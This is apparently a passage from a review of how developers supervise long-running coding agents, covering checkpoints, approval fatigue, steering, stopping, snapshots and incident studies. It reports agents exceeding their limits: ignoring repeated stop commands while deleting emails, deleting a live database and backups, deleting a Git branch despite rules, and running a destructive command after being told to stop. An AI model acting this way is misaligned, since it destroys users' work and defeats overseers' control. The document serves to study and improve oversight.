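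| Reason for stepping in | Desired check-in | Developers who gave this reason | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task | When instructions are ambiguous | 66% | 40% |
| It changed more than requested | When it departs from the plan | 59% | 34% |
| It used too much time or money | When time or token use exceeds expectations | 63% | 20% |

Wu and colleagues compared each reason developers gave for stepping in with each kind of check-in they wanted, and found significant links in 14 of the 70 pairs. They conclude that developers want agents to pause where they have seen agents go wrong. Some of these links could come from people who tick many boxes, but then stepping in to prevent a risky command should also be linked to wanting check-ins. Developers who had done so were not significantly more likely to want any particular check-in. Perhaps people want protection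 from commands that could delete a database whether or not they have had to stop one.

If experience shapes these preferences, new users may not know which checkpoints they need. A harness could pause by default before dangerous actions, as most developers want, and let each developer add other checkpoints later.

### An agent that learns when to ask

Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, tried to make an agent learn those preferences from a developer's decisions. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at important milestones. Hedwig, the agent they then built, handles each proposed action in three steps:

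1. The harness checks fixed rules, such as "never write to files under config/prod/". The model cannot override these.
2. A small statistical model scores the action using 13 properties, including the size of the change, its effect on other code, whether it involves security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. A higher score means that the developer probably doesn't need to be asked.
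3. Hedwig carries out high-scoring actions silently. It also carries out those in the middle range but flags them for later inspection. It stops and asks only about low-scoring ones.

In a demonstration, the cut-offs were 0.90 and 0.20. Each new decision adjusts the statistical model, so several refusals make Hedwig ask more often about similar changes, and several approvals make it ask less often. The agent can also stop on its own when it is uncertain. The summary at the end lists these stops separately from those the harness triggered.

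Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. They generated 20 past decisions for each and trained Hedwig on them. Hedwig then completed two small programming tasks, which involved 11 file changes. Another model judged which changes each developer would want to approve. For comparison, Claude Code did the same tasks with each developer's preferences written in its instruction file.

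| | Hedwig | Claude Code with written preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious developer: necessary stops made | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Cautious developer: unnecessary stops | 2 | 0 |
| Permissive developer: unnecessary stops | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig caught every change the cautious developer would have wanted to see, but interrupted the permissive developer unnecessarily. Claude Code failed to ask about two changes despite instructions to do so. With one run per condition and only 11 changes, the difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody knows yet whether real developers would think Hedwig stops at the right points.

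Another weakness of learning from approvals is that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference, as Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Their study drew on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, and about a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. An agent that treats careless approvals as informed decisions would stop asking for permission when the developer was no longer checking the requests. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which might reduce the problem.

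Its middle range may be the most useful part for an overnight run. At 21:00 the agent could make a doubtful but reversible change, flag it, and carry on without waking anyone.

### When a question still helps

An agent may notice an ambiguity too late for the user's answer to help much. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions, then supplied it at different points in the run, as if the user had just remembered it. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

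The best time to give agents missing information depended on what was missing. In one set of tasks with various software tools, agents solved 40% of tasks if they never learned the goal, 78% if they learned it a tenth of the way through, and 50% if they learned it after three-tenths. When the agents lacked an input, such as which data to use, a late answer could do harm: they solved 25% of tasks if they got it nine-tenths of the way through, compared with 33% if they never got it. In code repair, learning a missing constraint helped even near the end, raising success from 56% to 68%.

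The models did not time their questions well when the choice was left to them. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked any. Newer models may do better.

In *SWE-Clar* (2026), agents building new software from incomplete client requirements also did better when they asked all their questions before coding than when they could keep asking during the work. Two models each attempted 100 tasks both ways. About 30 tasks per model succeeded only when the questions came first, while seven tasks for one model and three for the other succeeded only when the agent could keep asking. Asking during the work may have gone worse because new answers kept changing the agent's earlier decisions.

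These results favour an early checkpoint, after the agent has read the code but before it has built much on its assumptions. The tasks in Gulati and colleagues' study involved at most 121 actions, so the percentages may not apply to long runs. If they did, the agent would have to ask about the purpose of a six-hour migration within about the first 36 minutes. A developer who leaves at 18:00 could then start the run at 17:15 and still be there to answer.

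### How often to stop

More frequent checkpoints take more of the developer's time but leave the agent less time to build on a mistake. A simple calculation shows how to balance the two.

Suppose that a review takes C minutes, that the agent takes a wrong turn every M minutes on average, and that it stops every T minutes. Reviews then cost C/T minutes for each minute of running. A wrong turn can come at any point between two checkpoints, so on average the agent builds on it for T/2 minutes before anyone notices. If the work up to the error is still good, only those T/2 minutes have to be redone. Since there are 1/M wrong turns per minute, the total is:

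cost per minute = C/T + T/(2M)

As T grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is smallest where its slope, −C/T² + 1/(2M), is zero:

T = √(2CM)

At that interval, reviewing costs exactly as much time as redoing work.

Young first published the formula in 1974 for deciding how often a long calculation should save its state. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives it for the same problem. When a computer crashes, it loses the work since the last save, which is also T/2 on average. Unlike a crash, which is obvious at once, an agent's wrong turn stays hidden until the next review.

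Sometimes the developer can't separate the good work from the bad and has to go back to the previous checkpoint. The developer then loses the whole interval's work, so the second term becomes T/M and the best interval is √(CM).

The following values are invented, with a wrong turn every 240 minutes on average:

| Situation | Best interval | Cost per hour of running |
|---|---|---|
| A review takes 10 minutes | 69 minutes | 17 minutes |
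| A review takes 2 minutes | 31 minutes | 8 minutes |
| A review takes 10 minutes, and an error means returning to the previous checkpoint | 49 minutes | 24 minutes |
| A review takes 10 minutes, plus 15 minutes to get back to other work | 110 minutes | 27 minutes |

The last row matters for developers who do something else while they wait. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites research in which programmers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption when fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture or security. A question that takes two minutes to answer may therefore disrupt a developer's other work for much longer.

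Judging by the second row, making reviews quicker may be the best way to reduce the total overhead. Cutting a review from ten minutes to two minutes reduces the overhead by more than half, even though the developer stops the agent more than twice as often. That only helps if the two-minute review is as good as the ten-minute one.

Nobody knows M for a real migration, but the best interval is not very sensitive to errors in it. If wrong turns come four times less often than assumed, the interval only doubles. It also doubles if a minute of the developer's time is worth four minutes of the agent's, instead of one as the formula assumes.

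The calculation also assumes that wrong turns come at a steady rate, that the interval is well below M, and that somebody is available at every stop. Above all, it assumes that the reviewer notices the error. Suppose instead that they notice it with probability q at each checkpoint. An error then survives for T × (1/q − 1/2) minutes on average, and the best interval becomes:

T = √(CM / (1/q − 1/2))

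If the reviewer notices only half of the errors, a ten-minute review should take place every 40 minutes instead of every 69, and the total time lost to reviews and errors rises from 17 to 30 minutes per hour. These figures assume that a reviewer who misses an error is just as likely to catch it at the next review. But a reviewer who doesn't know that refunds need the old transaction numbers will probably miss the problem at every checkpoint.

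### A test with four-minute tasks

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a more detailed version of this calculation. In their model, each step of a task can have its own probability of error, so checkpoints cluster around the less reliable steps. They used it to place checkpoints in three simulated tasks: filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing a cooking game. Forty-eight people supervised the agent and corrected its mistakes, sometimes at intermediate checkpoints and sometimes only at the end.

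With checkpoints, participants needed an average of 229 seconds per task instead of 265, or 13.5% less. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Each review also took 38% less time because participants had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

The experiment supports the basic trade-off, but its tasks suited the calculation. Every step was either right or wrong, and six of the seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one. In the researchers' preliminary study with real agents, people missed an error in five of 40 trials. Sometimes the result was debatable, such as a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. Design decisions in a payment migration are closer to that hotel choice than to a clear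 error such as an item missing from a shopping cart.

### Approval without reading

The most serious objection to checkpoints is that people may approve whatever they see. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handled permission requests. 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

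In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which exceeded what the user had authorised. Even in this experiment about oversight, people who had to approve actions one at a time accepted 40% of the overreaching ones they saw. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action.

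The interval calculation leads to more frequent stops when reviewers miss errors. But if the extra stops make reviewers less attentive, adding them could leave more errors in the code. In Anthropic's test, people caught fewer planted commands as the session went on.

A better approach is to stop the agent less often and give the user more information each time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and prompts that showed a command but not its effects contributed to 31. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but can run any code in that file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that approval prompts for single commands usually contain the least information, while those for plans and file edits contain more.

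Hall wants a checkpoint to record what has changed, what the agent has verified, what remains and what is blocked, with commands and results as evidence. In the migration, the developer might see "all 31 checkout tests pass, but I could not test saved cards" instead of a request to run another command. Salerno and colleagues add that a developer should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to delete a file with one command might try another.

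A fuller report can still reassure people without informing them. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 83% of participants agreed that checkpoints helped prevent harmful errors, but the researchers did not compare how many errors people missed with and without them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had found that green ticks seemed to make people more confident in wrong answers. If the agent's 20:00 report wrongly states that refunds still work, the developer may feel reassured and approve it.

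A team could estimate q by occasionally planting a known mistake in a copy of the project and seeing how often reviewers catch it. The same test would show whether a new report improved q. None of these studies measured whether checkpoints made developers feel more in control during a long run. If checkpoints did have that effect, the planted mistakes would show whether the feeling was justified.

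### Questions that nobody answers

An overnight run has the opposite problem, because a checkpoint may get no response. If the agent stops at 21:00 and the developer returns at 09:00, it loses 12 hours. Putting C = 720 into the formula gives an interval of almost ten hours, which is longer than the run. On this rough estimate, the migration should have no ordinary checkpoints after the developer goes to bed.

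Stops can still make sense while the developer is awake. They might read a short report on their phone at 19:00 and another at 20:15. After that, the harness can refuse dangerous actions instead of asking for approval. A refusal protects the live payment system as well as an unanswered question does, and it lets the agent continue with other work.

For the remaining questions, Bui and Evangelopoulos suggest that an agent should weigh the expected benefit of each message against the disruption to the developer, with silence as one option. They found no such calculation described in the public documentation of the five widely used coding agents they examined. The benefit would have to be large to justify waking someone at 22:00. A mistake that the developer can easily undo in the morning probably wouldn't qualify, but evidence that the shop was already charging customers twice would.

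The agent can also set a question aside and work on something else. When it finds the refund problem, it could write down the two options, leave the refund code as it is, and move on to subscriptions. By 09:00 the developer would have one clear question to answer and most of the work done. This works only if the agent recognises which other work depends on the answer. If subscriptions use the same transaction records as refunds, it may spend the last two hours writing code that depends on the unanswered question.

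## Steering, stopping and undoing

A developer who is awake during the run can send the agent a new instruction while it works, stop it, or return the project to an earlier state, without waiting for the agent to ask a question. Each of these actions does less than a developer might expect, and the details differ between products.

### Sending an instruction mid-run

A model can't read a new message while it is writing a reply or while a command is running. The harness holds the message and adds it to the prompt the next time it calls the model. *Queue steering*, a help page for the open-source agent OpenClaw, confirms that a new message does not interrupt a running tool call. In one setup it describes, the message waits until every tool call in the model's latest reply has finished. If the agent in the payment migration starts a 20-minute test suite at 20:00 and the developer sends a correction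 at 20:01, the model may not receive it until 20:20.

Some products let the developer choose whether a message steers the current run or is saved until it ends. In Codex, pressing Enter steers and pressing Tab saves, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI TUI Shortcuts and Slash Commands* (2026). Amazon's Kiro offers the same choice and steers by default, as *Queue steering* explains. GitHub's Copilot CLI treats every message sent during a task as steering. Amp used to save messages until the run ended but now delivers them as soon as it can. Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue* advises users who find this too abrupt to begin with "When done, then". A developer who types "also update the documentation" may therefore interrupt one agent but not another.

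Steering doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done, and it may not change the limits on the run either. *feat(app-server): turn/steer API* (Lin, 2026) describes a change to Codex's source code that gives other programs a dedicated way to steer a run. A steering message sent this way can't switch the model, the working folder or the sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can reach. If the developer writes at 20:00 that the agent must leave refunds alone, the model receives a new instruction, but the harness doesn't lock the refund code. The message produces an error if no run is active, so a correction that arrives just after the agent has finished won't start a new run.

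### Pressing stop

In Codex, Ctrl+C cancels the current operation, and pressing it twice ends the session. In Claude Code, the same keys cancel whatever the model is generating, according to Anthropic's *Keyboard shortcuts*. Stopping either agent this way does not undo its file edits or the effects of commands it has completed. Claude Code can also run commands in the background, so a developer who stops it should check whether a long import or a test server is still running.

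The stop command also has to reach the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) classifies 695 publicly documented incidents involving chatbots and other AI agents. In one, an alignment director at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent delete emails from her inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. In another, a Cursor agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it.

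Before leaving, the developer of the payment migration could start a harmless run and stop it from their phone to check that the stop command works.

### Returning to a snapshot

Claude Code takes a snapshot of the project's files each time the developer sends a prompt that starts a run. The developer can later restore the files, the conversation or both. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent prompts in a session and normally deletes them about 30 days after the last one.

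These snapshots don't help much with an overnight run. If the developer sent one prompt at 18:00, there is only one snapshot, and restoring it at 22:00 loses four hours of work. A correction sent mid-turn at 20:00 probably doesn't create another, because Anthropic describes the snapshots as tied to prompts that start a turn.

Restoring only the files or only the conversation from a snapshot can confuse the model. If the developer restores only the files, the model's history describes edits that no longer exist. If they restore only the conversation, the project contains edits that the model has no record of making.

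A restored snapshot also leaves several kinds of change in place:

- changes to files that the agent made with shell commands, such as a script that renames a function throughout the project
- edits by most subagents
- changes that the developer made by hand or that another session made, unless they affect the same files
- files that are links to other files, which Claude Code skips with a warning
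- anything outside the files, such as new rows in a test database

Restoring the 18:00 snapshot would therefore revert the files the agent edited directly but not those it changed with a script, which could leave a combination of file versions that never existed before.

Anthropic recommends the version-control program Git for permanent history. If the agent commits its work to Git after each stage, the developer can restore the files from any stage, whichever tool the agent used to change them. But Git doesn't restore a database stored outside the project.

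### Taking over after hours away

Even if every command works, the developer still has to know what to change. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating most of a job can make the remaining part harder. The operator of an automated plant mostly watches, but when something unusual happens, they have to take over a job they rarely practise, without a clear idea of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have time to do.

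Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants chose routes in a navigation task, with a computer's role ranging from no involvement to making every decision. At the levels in between, the computer made suggestions, acted with the participants' approval, or acted unless they objected. Then the computer failed, and participants had to choose routes without it.

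People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after it failed. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as people who worked by hand, but had a weaker understanding of what those facts meant. Intermediate levels of automation caused fewer problems. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people who only watch probably process information less actively than people who have to use it.

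This suggests that following the migration on a phone might not prepare the developer to take it over. Deciding how to treat a timed-out payment might prepare them better, because they would have to think through the consequences. But choosing a route is a small task compared with understanding four hours of changes to a program. Unlike the plant operator, the developer can stop the agent and take as long as they need to catch up. Unless the agent is working on a live system, being out of touch will probably delay them rather than cause an accident.

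Users may still prefer to start over rather than catch up on what the agent has done. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed usually started again with a new prompt. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) found that when the first result was poor, several people who were new to agents thought starting from scratch would be faster than asking for changes. One had asked an agent to remove a block of text from a slide, which seemed to take longer than making the other seven slides.

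Developers who restart a run don't need to understand the existing work, only what they want done differently. This works well after a one-minute run, but redoing a four-hour run takes another four hours, and the agent may change decisions they were happy with.

### Thirty incidents

Some developers step in and discover that the agent never had the limits they thought it had. *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, by the independent researcher Ting Yan, reconstructs 30 such incidents from public reports on GitHub. Fourteen involved Claude Code, 12 involved Codex, and four involved Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent.

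Yan asks what boundary each person relied on when they let the agent proceed without asking again, and calls this their "perceived control contract". It may rest on a rule that software enforces, an instruction that the model might ignore, a label on the screen or the agent's past behaviour. In one session, a person may treat all of these as equally firm. Yan compared the boundary each person expected with what the software enforced, and found four kinds of gap:

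| Gap | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Broken hard control.** The person understood an enforced limit correctly, but it failed. | 3 | Gemini CLI deleted a Git branch despite rules against it. |
| **Unclear enforcement.** The control worked as built, but the person couldn't see what it covered or what enforced it. | 17 | Claude Code loaded a folder's safety rules only when the agent opened files with one particular tool. |
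| **Soft instruction treated as hard.** The person relied on a written request as if software enforced it. | 5 | Someone asked to see a list of old notes before Gemini CLI deleted them. It deleted thousands of current ones. |
| **Unseen capability.** The person didn't know the agent or tool could do something. | 5 | A user's sign-in email address ended up in ten commits. |

In the branch incident, the developer had taken reasonable precautions by writing rules to block dangerous shell commands. Gemini CLI listed 14 of them as active, yet the agent twice deleted a local branch. A project contributor reproduced the fault and found that the program had loaded the rules but did not enforce them for shell commands. The developer recovered the branch from a remote copy.

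The other two broken controls were a Codex filter and a schedule. The filter should have hidden certain settings from the agent's commands, but a saved copy of the command environment brought them back. The schedule should have stopped after 17 runs, but it started 116 by its owner's count.

A control can work as designed and still mislead, as the folder with safety rules did. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent had instructions to prefer shell commands for reading and writing files, so it never used the tool that would have loaded the rules. One of its commands corrupted a file, and the damage had spread to the backups by the time the developer noticed days later. Preferring shell commands could also limit what a developer can undo, because Claude Code's snapshots don't include changes made with them.

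In three incidents, invisible rules also blocked an agent from doing something its user had clearly authorised. Codex's desktop app, for example, would not delete files even though its visible settings gave it full access without requiring approval. A hidden setting for each task was overriding the visible ones.

Yan concludes that most of the failures in this sample call for showing people what a control covers rather than making the control more reliable. That seems right for a hidden setting that overrides a visible one. The folder rules are harder to classify, since loading them was a documented feature and a user could fairly call it broken. One researcher classified every incident, and nobody repeated the classification.

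The sample also can't show how often any of this happens. A script ranked 1,161 reports by how clearly they described a serious action, an expected limit and an attempt to step in or recover. Yan read 90 of the highest-ranked reports and 16 from an earlier search, and kept those with enough detail to reconstruct. Several incidents came from the same underlying defect. The ratio of 17 to 3 therefore compares mechanisms in well-documented failures and doesn't measure how reliable the three products are.

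### Why stopping didn't settle matters

In 16 of the 30 incidents, people noticed the problem only after it had caused damage. In nine they noticed while the agent was acting, and in five they noticed after it had acted but before there were further effects. Nobody noticed before the action began, but the way Yan chose the incidents largely explains this. Each had to include an action or a change in the agent's controls with real consequences, so a mistake that somebody prevented would rarely qualify.

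Stepping in fully contained the problem in six incidents, partly contained it in eight, and failed in eight others. Nobody tried in five, and the result is unclear from the report in three.

Some attempts to intervene failed because people dealt with the step they could see but not its cause. One Codex user stopped a stalled compaction, but the next message started it again. Another reviewed a safety block and pressed "Continue", but according to the logs, the same block ended the work 15 times.

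In other cases, the agent responded by taking a new action. When a Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" during edits they hadn't requested, the agent stopped editing but then ran a Git command to reverse its changes. That command can destroy unsaved work, and the agent didn't first check whether the project contained any.

People also couldn't always tell what had already happened. One part of Codex reported an error even though another part had completed the change, and users who then tried again duplicated the work. In other reports, reopening an interrupted task displayed an old version of the conversation although the later work was still on disk, so users risked redoing it. Users who reported this fault traced it to the way Codex read a usage figure stored as a decimal, and Yan confirmed this in the source code. Codex's developers have since merged a fix, but it doesn't repair conversations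 that were already stuck.

After such an incident, a person needs to know which version of the project is real before deciding what to undo. In the reports that describe what people did next, most stopped relying on the agent to follow rules and added protections they could inspect. One person set up an automatic check on everything a subagent tries to write. Another refused to press "Continue" without knowing which steps it would repeat.

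### Takeover and rollback in other agents

Researchers have tested better ways for people to intervene, but mostly with agents that operate websites and apps. The agents' tasks took minutes, and people could often judge the result by looking at the screen, which is harder with a large program.

Shome and colleagues watched 31 people use two such agents, Operator and Manus, to plan a holiday, make slides or spend a budget. Manus accepted new messages while it worked, but some participants hesitated to send one in case it derailed the agent or lost its progress. Operator sometimes asked people to take over the browser to sign in to a website, but some thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". Others wanted a pause or stop button. People can therefore misunderstand the ways an agent lets them step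 in, or not dare to use them.

*DroidRetriever* (Bian, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct way to take over from an agent, in this case one that searches for information in phone apps. Users can interrupt at any time, tap the screen themselves, and then hand the phone back. The agent works out from the new screen how far the task has got. In a study with 22 participants, people stepped in during 33% of tasks and needed an average of only 2.6 steps when they did. Most interventions corrected errors, but one in eight was unnecessary because the agent could have recovered by itself.

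In another study, 12 of 13 participants considered the progress display and the ability to take over at any moment the most valuable features. Some said that knowing they could interrupt eased their worries about depending on the agent. One compared taking over to "rescuing a vacuum stuck in a corner". Taking over works when the person can see where the agent is stuck, but a developer who opens the payment migration at 22:00 sees many changed files, any of which might contain the problem.

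DroidRetriever has no rollback, though one participant wanted it. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built rollback into TaskVM, an agent that works across calendars, messaging and other apps. For each item in a task, TaskVM displays the value the user wants, the facts that must stay the same, and what the app currently shows. If the user pauses TaskVM and changes the goal, the harness discards any action the agent proposed for the old goal but hasn't yet carried out.

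TaskVM also separates actions by whether and how they can be undone. It can reverse clearing a checkbox. It can't unsend a message, but it can compensate by sending a correction. Completing a payment is irreversible. Before a rollback, users see which effects will remain.

In the main experiment, 37 people used TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface. Both interfaces replayed recorded runs, so the agent took the same steps and made the same mistakes in each.

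| | Chat interface | TaskVM |
|---|---|---|
| Felt in control of recovery (1–7) | 4.63 | 5.56 |
| Felt able to stop and redirect the agent (1–7) | 4.43 | 5.68 |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.36 | 5.54 |
| Participants who used rollback | 2 | 11 |
| Successful interventions at the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |

People felt much more in control with TaskVM but were no more successful at correcting the agent. The success rates are hard to interpret, so this may not mean that people felt more control without having more. Eighteen people succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat interface, and nobody with both. If the two results were unrelated, about nine people should have succeeded with both. Something in the design, such as which task people did with which interface, may have decided who succeeded. Yang and colleagues use the equal rates only to check that neither interface offered easier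 opportunities to step in.

A separate test without human participants is better evidence of actual control. TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six trials that required it, while two agents without a rollback command restored it in none of their eight trials. TaskVM took more than twice as long as either agent across the whole test. Its one failure in a set of harder tests involved rollback, so the feature people chose to use was also hard to make reliable.

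### The migration at hour four

Yan draws three design requirements from the incidents and offers them as ideas to test. An interface should show what each permission covers, what pressing stop has done, and which version of the work a recovery brings back. The payment migration is a difficult case for these requirements because nothing has gone wrong in the usual sense.

Suppose the developer checks the run at 22:00, four hours after it began. The agent has finished checkout and is halfway through subscriptions. At 19:15 it decided to create a new database table for the identifiers that prevent double charges. The code works, but the developer would have put the identifiers in the existing orders table.

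If the interface shows where permissions apply, the developer can see that the harness blocks changes to existing tests, whether the agent uses its editing tool or a shell command. They can also see that "keep the identifiers with the orders" would only be an instruction to the model, and that compaction might later remove it. This helps them decide whether to also put the new rule in a file or an automatic check. Showing the permissions wouldn't have prevented the agent's choice, because none of them covered it.

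After a developer presses stop, the interface could show that the agent had completed its last edit, that one test command was still running, and that the test database already contained a new table. The developer would then know whether everything had stopped and what the run had left behind. Without this information, they might restart the agent while the old test command was still writing to the same database.

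For the third requirement, assume the agent committed its work to Git at 19:00 and 20:30. The interface would list the 18:00 snapshot and both commits, with a note that restoring any of them would leave the table in the test database. Restoring the 20:30 commit wouldn't help, because it already includes the design the developer dislikes. Going back to 19:00 would remove that design along with three hours of work, much of which may be unrelated.

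The three requirements make it safer to stop and go back, but snapshots and commits record moments in time rather than the decision the developer objects to. To choose between steering and undoing, the developer needs to know how much of the later work depends on the table. They could ask the agent for a list of affected files and check it by searching the code for the table's name. If eight files use it, correcting the agent is probably less work, but if 60 do, returning to 19:00 may be safer than relying on the agent to find every reference.

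The agent could make this easier by putting each design decision in a separate commit. Git can reverse a single commit and keep later ones, as long as the later ones don't change the same lines. But code written at 21:30 may still use the removed table, so the developer would have to rerun the tests and repair whatever depended on it.
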